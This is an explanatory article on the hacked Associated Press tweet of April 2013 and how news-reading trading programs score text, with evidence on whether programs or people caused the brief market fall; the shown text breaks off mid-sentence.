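# News-reading trading programs and the false Associated Press tweet of 2013

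## The false tweet and the minutes that followed

A news-reading program is a trading program that turns text into orders to buy or sell, with no person in between. It can only place, change and cancel orders, but the text it reads can come from anywhere, so a stranger with no money in the market might be able to move prices by planting a false story. How serious the danger is depends on how these programs, and the people and other programs around them, respond to a false story.

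On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, and posted a false report that bombs had gone off in the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% in a little over two minutes and had recovered by about 13:13 Eastern time. Some later writers call the episode the "Hack Crash".

### From the email to the recovery

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Indictment USA v. Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018), a group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army emailed AP employees that day from an account it had already broken into at unhcr.org, the domain of the United Nations refugee agency. The email linked to a website, controlled by the hackers, that asked for AP login details, and at least one employee entered them. This trick is called phishing, or spearphishing when the message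 is tailored to a particular person or company. The hackers used the details to get into AP's Twitter account and change its password. In a tweet reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles*, the AP reporter Mike Baker wrote that the hack came less than an hour after he and some colleagues received "an impressively disguised phishing email".

At 13:07:50, the Associated Press account, which had nearly two million followers, falsely tweeted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) gives that time and uses the tweet as a natural experiment on how traders of different speeds respond to news.

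Traders had reasons to believe the tweet. It came from the verified account of one of the most trusted news agencies in the world. Two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier, and investors were still on edge, according to a Reuters report in The Fiscal Times, *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). Prosecutors had charged the surviving suspect only the day before the tweet. Nobody has measured how much the bombing added to the market's fall, but a report of explosions in Washington must have seemed much more plausible that week than it would have a month earlier.

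In Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013), Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex put the fast trading firms' first response at 15 seconds after the tweet. The trader Manoj Narang, in CBS News' *How a fake tweet sent the Dow plunging*, put the start of the fall in prices at 22 seconds. Whether people or programs sold first is still in dispute. Selling then increased, and prices kept falling until about 13:10.

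The first definite denials came in tweets from two reporters. At 13:10:02 Sam Hananel of the AP wrote "Please Ignore AP Tweet on explosions, we've been hacked". Four seconds later Evan McMorris-Santoro, a correspondent who was in the White House basement, passed on the false message with a note that the account seemed hacked. Prices turned at almost the same moment. The tweets are the obvious explanation, though Reuters also described traders who had begun to doubt the story on their own.

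The official denials were slower. The Associated Press (2013) reports that it issued its formal statement at 13:12. By 13:13 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the best-known index of US shares, was roughly back to normal. The President's spokesman, Jay Carney, did not begin his daily briefing until three minutes later, at 13:16. In The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney, 4/23/2013* (2013), the first questioner announces the hack, and Carney replies that the President is fine and that he was just with him.

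### How far prices fell

The Dow, an index of thirty large companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or just under 1%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare* (2013). The S&P 500, a broader index of five hundred companies, fell 0.93%, according to a Reuters figure in the International Business Times.

The E-mini, the most traded futures contract on the S&P 500, fell a little further. Its value rises and falls with the index. A week after the tweet, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, discussed the episode with its technology advisory committee. In the transcript, CFTC (2013), Bryan Durkin of the exchange group CME says the contract fell from 1573 to 1557, a 1% drop, and returned to 1573, all within five minutes. More than 620,000 E-mini contracts changed hands between 13:09 and 13:12.

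The most finely timed record is from Canada. Baldauf and Mollner found that the price of a Toronto-listed fund tracking the S&P 500 fell from 18.085 to 17.915 Canadian dollars, about 0.95%, in just over two minutes. By 13:10:00, 489 of the 2,113 other Toronto-listed securities they could classify had fallen, 219 had risen and 1,405 were unchanged. Bank shares tended to fall and mining shares to rise. Gold also rose briefly, by about $5 an ounce, while oil and the yield on US government bonds dipped.

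Estimates of the value "lost" range from $100 billion to $200 billion, but they disagree less than that range suggests. Each multiplies a percentage fall by the total value of some set of shares, so the result depends on which shares are included and when the measurement starts and ends. Reuters calculated $136.5 billion from a 0.93% fall in the S&P 500, which was worth about $14.6 trillion. Scott O'Malia, the commissioner who chaired the committee meeting, cited $100 billion and an 11-point drop in the same index. Eleven points was about 0.7% at the time, and 0.7% of $14.6 trillion is $102 billion, which may be where his number came from.

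CBS applied the $200 billion figure to the Dow, which cannot be right. A 1% fall equals $200 billion only if the shares are worth about $20 trillion. That is more than the whole S&P 500, and the Dow's thirty companies are only part of that index. Tucker (2013), in *My Kingdom for a Tweet…*, applied the same figure to the entire US stock market, where it makes sense.

The measured size of the drop depends just as much on the starting point. Prices had been rising all morning, so the Dow's low was only 13 points below the previous day's close.

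These are paper values, calculated by applying the new price to every share in existence, though very few shares changed hands in those minutes. Owners who kept their shares lost nothing from the drop, and the Dow finished the day up 152 points. The real losses fell on people who sold near the bottom and did not buy back in time, and that money went to the buyers. Nobody has published a reliable total for those losses, but it would be far smaller than $100 billion.

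### The hackers and the charges

The Syrian Electronic Army supported Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, in the civil war that had begun two years earlier. In ABC News' *Washington Post Hacked, Syrian Electronic Army Claims Responsibility* (2013), a self-described member called it a loose organisation of college-aged hackers and denied that it took money from the government. Outside analysts suspected that it had links to the government.

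By April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army had a long record of hijacking news organisations' accounts. In 2012 it put false reports about the Syrian war on a Reuters Twitter account. In March 2013 it apparently took over the BBC's weather account and announced that Lebanon was distancing itself from the Milky Way. *Fake AP tweet latest hacking claimed by pro-Assad 'army'* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) lists this among several such pranks. A week before the AP hack, the group used the same unhcr.org domain to collect the passwords of more than 40 National Public Radio employees. It claimed the AP tweet within minutes or hours, in a boast ending with the hashtag "ByeByeObama".

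US prosecutors took years to name anyone in public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, from March 2016, accused Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar of a conspiracy that included a hoax about a terrorist attack, and the FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to their arrest. A second complaint accused Dardar and another man, Peter Romar, of extorting money from hacked businesses. In May 2018, with a five-year time limit about to run out on some of the crimes, a grand jury indicted Agha and Dardar on one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and nine of aggravated identity theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*, the computer fraud conspiracy count carries up to 5 years in prison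 and the wire fraud conspiracy count up to 20. Romar had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016, but The Washington Times (2018) reported that Agha and Dardar were still at large, so no court had tested the account of the AP hack.

None of the eleven counts in the indictment is for market manipulation. The stated motives are propaganda and revenge on Assad's critics, and the paragraph on the AP has nothing about share prices. On this evidence, the hackers may not have been thinking about the stock market.

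### Orders, quotes and the people who make markets

An order is an instruction to an exchange. A limit order specifies a security, a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at whatever price is available. A cancel order withdraws an earlier limit order that is still waiting to be filled.

A limit order that is not matched immediately stays on the exchange's list as a quote, a standing offer to buy or sell at a stated price that anyone can accept until its owner cancels it. The spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. For the Toronto fund, the spread was nearly always one cent, the minimum, before the tweet and sometimes wider afterwards.

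A market maker is a trader who keeps quotes on both sides and earns the spread by buying a little below the going price and selling a little above it. The danger in this business is news. If a share suddenly becomes worth less, a faster trader can sell to the market maker at the old price before the quote is gone. Baldauf and Mollner, adapting a model by Budish, Cramton and Shim, write the balance between the income and the danger as

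$$\lambda_{jump}\cdot \Pr\left(|J|>\tfrac{s}{2}\right)\cdot E\left(|J|-\tfrac{s}{2}\,\Big|\,|J|>\tfrac{s}{2}\right)=\lambda_{invest}\cdot\tfrac{s}{2}$$

where *s* is the spread, *J* is the size of a jump in the share's value, and the two lambdas are the rates at which jumps and ordinary investors arrive. On the right is what a slow market maker earns, half a spread per investor. On the left is what the same market maker loses to faster traders whenever the value jumps by more than half a spread. If jumps become larger or more frequent, the left side grows, and the spread has to widen until the two sides balance again. A report of bombs in the White House makes large jumps look likely, whether or not it is true.

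A market maker can also withdraw from the market. Paul Sacks, a gold trader in New York, told Reuters that he pulled all his bids and offers as soon as gold began to behave oddly, because he wanted to know why. Decisions like his reduce liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Liquidity consists largely of other people's quotes, so it can disappear without anyone selling a share. Each sale after that lowers the price more than it would have before.

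High-frequency traders are firms whose programs react within thousandths of a second or faster. By one estimate they accounted for about half of US share trading in 2013, and many of them are market makers. Their speed mostly helps them cancel quotes and post new ones. In Toronto, brokers with faster clients avoided bad trades just after the tweet and returned early for good ones. They traded relatively less through their standing quotes in the first moments, by 11.55 lots a second (a lot is usually 100 shares), and relatively more from then until 13:10, by 46.29 lots.

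### What a program can do and what can influence it

People and programs alike did all of this trading by placing, changing and cancelling orders. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, and its action space is the full set of things it can do. Baldauf and Mollner use the term "action space" this way for the market makers in their model, who choose whether to pay for speed and which limit and cancel orders to send. A trading program's action space is tiny, and it doesn't include sending an email or calling the White House to check the tweet.

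An agent's input range, as distinct from its action space, is the full set of sources whose content can change what it does. A chess program has a small action space and a small input range, since it makes only legal moves and takes in only the board position. A price-following program reacts to the prices, quotes and volume the market sends it, and reads no text. A news-reading program has the same action space, but its input range also includes whatever its news sources carry. At the committee meeting, O'Malia expressed concern about the variety of new electronic "inputs" that could hit markets instantly. The market analyst Larry Tabb told him that looking at Twitter alone was no use, because "People are pulling information from everywhere".

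A price-following program could not have read the AP tweet, but it could have reacted to it indirectly, by selling when prices fell because others had read it. Supurna Vedbrat, another member of the committee, wanted regulators to distinguish the false information from the trading signals that the resulting price moves set off.

So the first question about 23 April is what caused the fall. If people read the tweet and sold, and programs then followed the price down, the episode is at best indirect evidence about programs that read news. It is also unclear whether anything malfunctioned, since Durkin called the fall rapid but "orderly", and selling was reasonable for anyone who believed the report.

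The second question is what the case shows about agents that read a very wide range of inputs but can take very few kinds of action. One view is that an agent that can only place orders is contained, because however badly a story misleads it, all it can do is trade. The opposing view is that every source it reads gives outsiders another way to act through it. Tero Karppi, a media scholar interviewed in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015), leaned towards the second view. He expected "unpredictable consequences" once systems analysed what spreads on Twitter and made decisions based on it faster than people can respond.

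## How a trading program turns a news item into an order

Trading firms keep their news-reading programs secret, but some of their data suppliers publish detailed manuals. The most complete is RavenPack's *User Guide and Service Overview for WRDS Users* (2016). RavenPack turns news stories into numerical scores and sells them to trading firms and researchers, so its guide covers most of what happens between the arrival of a story and the decision to trade. The best public descriptions of the decision itself are in academic papers and a research report by the data company Bloomberg.

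### From a story to an order

A story reaches RavenPack as a digital message from a newswire, a press-release service or one of more than 19,000 web sources. RavenPack's computers record its arrival time to the millisecond and split the text into parts that software can analyse. On average they send out the scores 250 milliseconds after the story arrives, though a long article can take 600. That is much faster than a person can read, but slow for high-frequency traders.

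A subscriber can also look up who published the story. RavenPack ranks publishers from 1 ("Fully accountable, reputable, and impartial") to 10 ("Unverifiable, fake, and fabricating") and lets subscribers decide how to use the ranks. The rank is the system's closest measure of whether a story is true, but it applies to the publisher rather than the story. If someone breaks into a trusted publisher's account and posts a false story, that story gets the publisher's rank.

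Next, the software looks for names. RavenPack keeps a database of nearly 200,000 companies, places, currencies and other entities, along with nicknames such as BofA for Bank of America. The software then compares the headline with thousands of templates. One template fits any headline in which a company files for bankruptcy in some place. When a template matches, the software assigns the story to one of more than 2,000 kinds of event and gives each company a role, since news of a takeover usually means something different for the buyer than for the company being bought.

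A report about the White House doesn't name a company, so a program needs another rule that links the US government to something it can buy or sell before it can trade on the news. The natural choice is the E-mini or a fund that tracks the whole market.

The software then gives the story several scores from 0 to 100. Relevance is 100 for a company at the centre of the event, at least 90 for one in the headline, and 20 for a bank that only issued a rating. Tone is 50 for neutral news, higher for good news and lower for bad. To set the tone score, the software starts from financial experts' ratings of each kind of event and adjusts for details such as the number of dead and injured or the strength of the language. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2018) studied inaccurate scores and found that scores can move prices by themselves.

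The novelty score is 100 for the first story about an event, 75 for the second within 24 hours, 56 for the third, and so on down to zero. RavenPack advises users to consider acting only on stories that score 100, because later ones may affect the price less. A program that follows this advice avoids trading on old news, but it trades when only one source has the story and the evidence is weakest, and it ignores the later reports that would confirm it.

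RavenPack's example is the loss of a Malaysia Airlines plane over Ukraine on 17 July 2014. From a Dow Jones headline, the software produced a record for Ukraine with relevance 100, novelty 100 and tone 29, and filed the event under industrial accidents. Someone had shot the plane down, but the headline mentioned only a crash. Sixteen minutes later, a Daily Express headline produced a record for the airline itself, again with a tone of 29. A second tone score, which combines several methods, was 50, or neutral. The guide's sample trading rule for this score is to buy above 50, sell short below 50 and do nothing at 50. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) A program following that rule would not have traded on the loss of the plane.

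Most designs set a wider neutral zone than this. Feuerriegel and Prendinger (2018), in *News-based trading strategies*, write the tone of an announcement *A* as *S(A)* and choose two thresholds:

$$\text{buy if } S(A)>\theta_S^{+},\qquad \text{sell short if } S(A)<\theta_S^{-}$$

The program does nothing between the thresholds. Researchers tested this rule on German company announcements from 2004 to 2011, along with a stricter version that trades only if the share price has already been moving in the same direction as the news. The stricter version partly follows prices. Prices had been rising all morning on 23 April 2013, so it would probably not have sold until other traders had started the fall.

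The program also has to decide how much to trade. Bloomberg tested some portfolios that put the same amount into every chosen share, and others that took larger positions the further a share's score was from the average. Its fastest strategy trades every few minutes, uses only shares with a perfect score and 100% confidence, and closes each position at the end of the interval. Bloomberg did not include trading costs, and warns that they could eliminate the profits of some of these strategies.

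Finally, the program selects the type of order. A market order will almost certainly go through, but after alarming news the price may be much worse than the one quoted when the program selected the trade. A limit order prevents that but may sell nothing. The program then checks the order against any pre-trade limits, which are caps on size, price or exposure, and sends it to the exchange.

### Paid feeds and raw tweets

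All of this is easier with a machine-readable news feed, a paid service that delivers stories already tagged by company, topic and tone. Dow Jones, Reuters and Bloomberg have offered these feeds, which the industry calls "elementized", since 2006, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. If the item is a jobs figure, the program may not have to interpret any language, because it can compare the published number with the forecast and trade on the difference.

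At the CFTC committee meeting, Larry Tabb explained that tweets are harder for trading programs to use than paid news feeds. A paid feed comes from a known publisher in a fixed format, and subscribers can test a trading rule on years of its old stories. With a tweet, a program has to determine who wrote it, whether that person knows anything, what the words mean in context, and how prices reacted to similar messages in the past, of which there were few in 2013.

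Tabb thought the same tweet from his own account would have had no effect. Because it came from the AP, people treated it as a free version of an expensive news service. He was sure that the same report on the Dow Jones feed would have caused a much more severe reaction. If he was right, a false story would do the most damage on the channels that are hardest to break into.

Another participant, Keith Fishe, was more sceptical about the paid feeds. He said programs mostly use them for economic numbers and other data, and that trading on their prose is risky because text analysis is "not an exact science". Moving a comma can change the meaning of a sentence.

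Some firms were already trying to make tweets safer to use. John Lothian told the committee about one that scored tweets about a company as positive or negative and assessed whether their sources were good. Checking sources helps against anonymous rumours, but a tweet from the AP's verified account would have passed the check.

### Scoring the AP tweet word by word

The simplest way to score tone is to give each word a value and add the values up. Two days after the hack, Fortune said the Dow Jones and Reuters services worked this way, and guessed that the words in the AP tweet would get "a pretty negative rating". Real word lists are long, and one of RavenPack's methods uses more than 12,000 words, phrases and combinations.

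Suppose that "explosions" has a weight of −3, "injured" has a weight of −2, and every other word in the tweet counts as zero. These weights, and the other numbers in this example, are only illustrative. The tone of the tweet is then −3 − 2 = −5. Suppose also that the program multiplies the tone by three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\text{tone}\times\text{relevance}\times\text{novelty}\times\text{source}$$

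Relevance to the US market is 1, because the report concerns the president. Novelty is 1, because no one else has reported the explosions. The AP's verified account has a source value of 0.9. The score is −5 × 1 × 1 × 0.9 = −4.5.

If the threshold for selling is −3 and the program sells 20 E-mini contracts for every point beyond it, a score of −4.5 leads it to sell 1.5 × 20 = 30 contracts. The E-mini stood at about 1573 before the fall, so the program might send a limit order to sell 30 contracts at 1571 or better.

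Every input to this calculation is accurate. The tweet contained those words, was the first report of the explosions, concerned the president, and came from the AP's account. There were no explosions, but the formula has no input for whether a report is true, so the score would also have been −4.5 if the bombs had been real.

The source value helps the program ignore posts from unknown accounts. The same words from an unknown account with a value of 0.1 would score −0.5, and the program would do nothing. But the hackers had the AP's password, so the program gave their message the AP's source value of 0.9.

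The program can also mistake a denial for more bad news. Sam Hananel's tweet asking people to ignore the false report contained one word on the list, "explosions", so its tone is −3. The other three numbers can bring that score closer to zero but can't make it positive, so the correction wouldn't prompt the program to buy back what it had sold. A longer list could include phrases such as "ignore" and "we've been hacked", but only if its makers thought of them beforehand.

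Programs that learn from examples don't check the facts either. Bloomberg trained its software to imitate people who had labelled stories and tweets as bullish, bearish or neutral, according to how an investor who owned the share would feel after reading them. By that standard "bearish" is the correct label for the AP tweet, since anyone who owned American shares and believed it would have been alarmed. The software also gives a confidence figure from 0 to 100, but this is the probability that the label is right, so a false story can still score 100.

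A warning that a report may be false can arrive as a separate message. Dataminr, a New York company that scanned tweets and sent alerts to hedge funds, warned its clients that the AP tweet might be wrong before the AP announced the hack, according to The Week. But the warning was Dataminr's second alert, so a program that sold on the first would already have traded.

### How tweets became a trading input

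In 2009 the software company StreamBase released a connector that fed tweets directly into trading systems, according to Finextra's *StreamBase partners Gnip to integrate social data in CEP platform*. Its technology chief, Richard Tibbetts, argued that traders looking for an edge should be "dirty", meaning they should use information that others avoid. Finextra warned at the time, four years before the AP hack, that "unscrupulous Twitterers" could use the connector to spread disinformation.

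The connector could send tweets as well as take them in, for example to tell staff about a trading opportunity or a fault, according to Global Custodian's *StreamBase Now Connected To Twitter*. Some of StreamBase's customers may therefore have had trading programs that could do more than place and cancel orders.

Few firms seem to have traded on tweets at first. Institutional Investor reported that StreamBase was working with "a couple of hedge funds" that traded on news. According to Fortune, the Harvard professor Chris Malloy estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were evaluating whether to add things like news articles to their programs. His estimate covered firms considering news in general, not firms already trading on tweets.

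In April 2013, social media became a more official source of market news. The previous July, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, had written on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in June. Netflix did not issue a press release. Its shares, which were already rising that day, went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, investigated whether Hastings had broken the rule against giving important company news to some investors before others.

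The SEC (2013) decided not to take action, and on 2 April it published guidance that allowed companies to announce important news on social media if they had told investors beforehand which accounts they would use. Without that notice, the SEC reasoned, investors would have to monitor a growing number of possible channels. The guidance covers fair access to news and does not address stolen passwords. But it gave traders a good reason to follow companies' official accounts, and hackers can use a list of those accounts to choose targets.

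Two days later, Engadget's *Bloomberg terminals now pull in real-time Twitter feeds* (2013) included the text of Bloomberg's announcement. Many professional traders follow the markets on these terminals. Bloomberg sorted the tweets by company, type of asset, person and topic, and let users set alerts for unusual bursts of messages about a company. Because people read the terminals, this change mainly gave human traders a faster way to see a tweet. The AP hack came 19 days after the announcement.

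Even after the false tweet, Bloomberg made a further agreement with Twitter in 2015 to provide a live feed of tweets chosen by its editorial staff, along with sentiment analysis (Fortune, 2015).

### Reading with language models

In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published the word list that researchers know best. They made it because general-purpose lists often counted neutral financial terms as negative, according to the short history in *AI Trading* (2026). Word lists are still popular because they are inexpensive and anyone can see how they produce a score, as *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, but they handle word order and context badly.

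A language model interprets each word using the words around it, so it can usually tell a report of explosions from a request to ignore such a report. FinBERT, a fairly small model trained on financial text, gives a passage a label such as positive or negative. The much larger models behind chatbots often need no special training for this task, so a firm can give one a headline and ask in plain English what it means for a share.

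In research, language models have largely replaced word lists. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the lists mainly as baselines. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) compares six methods on 973,481 news items about 3,452 companies, published between January 2010 and January 2026. The methods include the Loughran-McDonald word list, FinBERT and Meta's large model LLaMA-3. Trading on LLaMA-3's scores gave the best risk-adjusted return after costs of 0.05%, although its advantage varied with the kind of news.

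Smaller models are still faster. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) reports that FinBERT takes about 50 milliseconds per document and OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) takes one to two seconds. GPT-4 was more accurate but cost 300 to 500 times as much per document. FinLlama, a version of Meta's Llama adapted for finance, now reportedly matches GPT-4's accuracy at a cost closer to FinBERT's. A firm that competes on milliseconds still has a reason to keep a small model or a word list, while one that holds shares for days can wait for a larger model.

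Some newer systems combine the steps. *Analogy-Driven Financial Chain-of-Thought (AD-FCoT)* (2025) describes trading agents that read the news, forecast prices and feed the forecasts into trading decisions. Such a system may have no separate tone score to inspect.

It is much less clear how many firms trade this way. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds, surveyed 150 fund managers who look after about $788 billion, according to its *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’*. Pai (2025), in *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*, reported that 95% of them used generative AI in their work, up from 86% in 2023. But that figure would include a manager who only uses a chatbot to summarise documents. A more useful figure, from the Financial Times' *Hedge funds seek an edge by using AI’s speed*,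 is that 58% thought AI would play a bigger part in how they invest within the next year, compared with 20% in 2023.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply after ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that funds that adopted it earned 2 to 4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. But Morningstar's *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026), which draws on its analysts' notes on about 3,200 investment strategies a year, concludes that AI is speeding up research while investment decisions "remain the frontier". None of these surveys counts the programs that turn text into orders without human involvement, so nobody outside the industry knows how much trading they do.

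## Did programs or people sell first?

Price-following programs can't have started the fall on 23 April 2013, because they react to price changes and prices hadn't yet fallen. The first sales in response to the false report must have come from people who knew about it or from news-reading programs.

### The case that programs read the tweet

Many commentators blamed programs at first. The day after the tweet, Businessweek's *How Many HFT Firms Actually Use Twitter to Trade?* (2013), about high-frequency trading (HFT), reported a consensus that "a handful of trading algorithms" had responded by selling stocks, bonds and commodities, but warned that it would take months to find out exactly what had happened. The consensus was wrong about at least US government bonds, whose yields dipped, which means their prices rose.

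Joseph Saluzzi's firm, the New Jersey broker Themis Trading, gave the same explanation in verse. Its *Fake Tweets and Broken Markets* includes the line "News-algos did pounce" and then criticizes fragmented markets and "insane speeds". Saluzzi was already a well-known critic of high-frequency trading, so the episode suited an argument his firm had been making for years.

The speed of the fall is weak evidence about who sold first. *Robo Trades Distort Markets* (2013), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes CNBC's argument that programs were to blame because prices had fallen too quickly for the sellers to be people who had read the news and decided what to do. But the fall lasted more than two minutes, and a trader with an order screen open could have read the twelve-word tweet and sold within ten seconds. Price-following programs can also make a fall steep after someone else has started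 it.

The market probably recovered because people read the denials and bought, and price-following programs followed it back up. BuzzFeed News' *How Your Tweets Could Crash The Global Economy* describes another view, that news-reading programs gave the tweet heavy weight because it came from the AP, then identified it as a fake and corrected their trades. This is hard to believe of programs that added up word scores, since they would probably have scored Sam Hananel's denial as more bad news.

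### Evidence from a data company's mistakes

The best support for the view that programs sold first comes from a study that did not examine the tweet. Von Beschwitz and colleagues tested whether programs trade on the scores that RavenPack attaches to news stories. Bad news lowers share prices whether or not a program reads it, so the researchers used RavenPack's mistakes to compare equally important stories that had different scores.

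RavenPack began selling fast scores for the Dow Jones Newswire in April 2009. In 2011 and 2012 it released new versions of its software that were better at recognising which companies an article was about. RavenPack also ran each version on old articles going back to February 2004, so the researchers could compare the relevance score subscribers had received at the time with the score the best software would have given.

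The researchers selected articles that the newest version of the software rated at least 90 out of 100 for relevance to a company. The older version had also rated most of them highly, so subscribers' programs had a signal to trade on. For a few articles, it had missed the connection to the company. People reading the newswire could still see that those articles mattered, but programs relying on the score could not. If programs trade on the scores, prices should respond faster to the articles that the older version rated correctly.

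The main sample covered April 2009 to September 2012 and contained 321,912 pairs of an article and a company, of which 7,342 were misses. For each pair, the researchers measured how much of the price response came early:

$$\text{speed}=\frac{|r_{-1,5}|}{|r_{-1,5}|+|r_{6,120}|}$$

Here $r_{-1,5}$ is the change in the share price from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and $r_{6,120}$ is the change from then until two minutes after the article. The cutoff is five seconds because a program can easily react in that time, while a person can't read an article and act on it that quickly.

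They then repeated the comparison on articles from before April 2009. RavenPack had not yet released these scores, so nobody could have traded on them. If the two groups of articles differed in some hidden way, the difference should have shown up in the earlier period too.

| Effect of a correct high-relevance score | After the launch | Before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two-minute price response that came in the first five seconds (average 13.2%) | +1.3 percentage points | about 0 |
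| Share of two-minute trading volume that came in the first five seconds (average 5.8%) | +0.5 percentage points | about 0 |
| Price move in the direction of the story's tone, first five seconds | +0.45 basis points | +0.11, not statistically significant |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so the last effect is less than half a cent on a $100 share. It is tiny, but it appeared after the launch, which is good evidence that the scores themselves caused it.

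The older software sometimes made the opposite mistake, which is closer to what happened with the AP tweet. It gave a high relevance score to an article that hardly concerned the company. In the first five seconds after such an article, prices moved 0.56 basis points further in the direction of its tone after the launch than before it. The average price began to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly when a fast human reader would have finished the article. The estimated reversal was large enough to cancel the extra move, but it was not statistically significant, with only 20,588 such articles across both periods.

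Programs were trading on text by 2013, and they sometimes moved prices when the text didn't justify it. It is less clear that this shows who sold on 23 April. The fall that day was about 95 basis points, more than 200 times the effect of a correct score. That comparison is a little unfair, since the study averaged over a huge number of routine articles and could detect only RavenPack's influence. The researchers expect the total effect of automatic news reading to be much larger.

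A more serious problem is that the study covered company news on a paid feed with years of history. It also found that traders relied more on RavenPack's scores where those scores had worked before. When RavenPack's recent record in an industry was better by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the effect of its scores on prices grew by 57% to 100%. Such careful traders would have had little reason to trust a program with tweets in April 2013, because there was almost no record of how well programs had done with them.

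The study's introduction mentions the AP tweet and the disagreement over who caused the fall, without favoring either explanation. Its timing results make it harder to blame programs, because the extra reaction to RavenPack's scores came within five seconds, and on 23 April the market took longer than that to react at all.

### The 15-second gap

Eric Hunsader estimated that the first high-frequency reaction came 15 seconds after the tweet, which would be 13:08:05. Manoj Narang estimated that the fall began 22 seconds after the tweet, which would be 13:08:12. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, and according to Fortune most of them react only to certain market-moving events, such as the monthly jobs figure. Hunsader concluded that people traded first and that programs built to follow the market then joined in.

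Fifteen seconds is about 50 times as long as RavenPack needed to score a story in those years. A person would naturally take about that long to notice the tweet, understand it, perhaps ask a colleague about it, and enter an order.

A week later, the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee discussed the delay (*Technology Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2013). Keith Fishe said that "a pretty good lag" between the tweet and the trade that moved the market made it hard to believe that a program had read the tweet and sold. Scott O'Malia also thought the reaction was slow for modern trading, and asked whether a different set of participants was responsible.

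Larry Tabb said that trading on tweets was new and that "there aren't a ton of folks doing it". He therefore thought the same words on the Dow Jones feed would have caused a much larger fall. If he was right, the mildness of the actual fall suggests that few programs were reading the tweet. But nobody has tested his prediction, and he did not say that no programs traded on Twitter.

Estimates of the delay vary. *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, by a trader named Brown, uses his own charts to put the start of the selling two minutes after the tweet. This can't be right for the whole market, because the Toronto fund had nearly reached its lowest price by then. Brown gives the time of the tweet as 13:07, without the 50 seconds, so he may have counted from the start of that minute and noticed the fall only when it became steep, at around 13:09.

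More recent data show how the market behaves when programs do read tweets. Scharnowski (2026), in *Social media, high-frequency trading, and market making after-hours*, compared the exact times of President Trump's tweets from January to early November 2020 with the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, recorded every thousandth of a second. The price became more volatile within a second of a tweet, and the volatility subsided after about ten seconds. No person could have reacted within a second, so Scharnowski concludes that programs were monitoring Twitter and trading on it automatically.

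Most of those tweets were much less alarming than a report of bombs in the White House, yet the market reacted at least 15 times faster than it had in 2013. If many programs had been trading on the AP's tweets in 2013, the market should have reacted visibly within a second or two.

The gap doesn't rule out programs completely. Hunsader and Fishe were talking about activity large enough to notice, and the E-mini is so heavily traded that a program could have sold a few contracts earlier without moving the price. A designer might also have set a program to wait, for example until a certain number of other accounts had repeated the tweet.

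Hunsader also suggested that some programs may have processed the bad news without trading on it, then sold sooner than usual once prices began to fall. Such programs would use both text and prices, as did the stricter rule that researchers tested on German company announcements. If he was right, people sold first, but the false tweet still influenced the programs directly. He seems to have inferred this from the speed of the selling, but programs that followed only prices could also have sold that fast.

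Richard Brown, who ran the automated news business at Thomson Reuters, also blamed people. He told The Trade that the fall was probably a human response because so many people had seen the tweet, and that electronic trading had sped up both the fall and the recovery. His business sold news to trading programs, so he had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. Hunsader's opinion is more persuasive than Brown's or Saluzzi's because he had no such reason to blame people. He compared the machines to lemmings and accused high-frequency traders of preying on mutual funds, but he still thought that people had made the first trades.

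### How fast firms traded in Toronto

The most detailed public evidence on who traded comes from the Toronto Stock Exchange's records for the day, which the exchange gave to Baldauf and Mollner. Unlike most trading data, these records usually identify the broker on each side of a trade. The researchers used them to study passive trades, in which someone else accepts a broker's quote.

The study divided the day into three periods. The first ran from the opening at 9:30 to 13:07:40 and was the baseline. The second was a 30-second window around the tweet, from 13:07:40 to 13:08:10. It began ten seconds before the tweet because the exchange's clock and Twitter's might not have matched. The third ran from 13:08:10 to 13:10:00, just before the first clear denial.

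The researchers measured each broker's speed from its trading that morning. Whenever the best offer to buy rose or the best offer to sell fell, traders raced to post quotes at the new price, and the fastest got to the front of the queue. The researchers calculated what share of the first 100 lots traded at each new price each broker had filled passively. They converted these shares into an index from 0 for the slowest broker to 1 for the fastest.

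Of the 90 brokers (counting all anonymous traders as one), 86 scored 0.2 or less and only two scored 0.8 or more. But those two accounted for 38.1% of passive trading that morning.

The researchers then estimated how the number of lots that broker *i* traded passively in second *t* depended on its speed:

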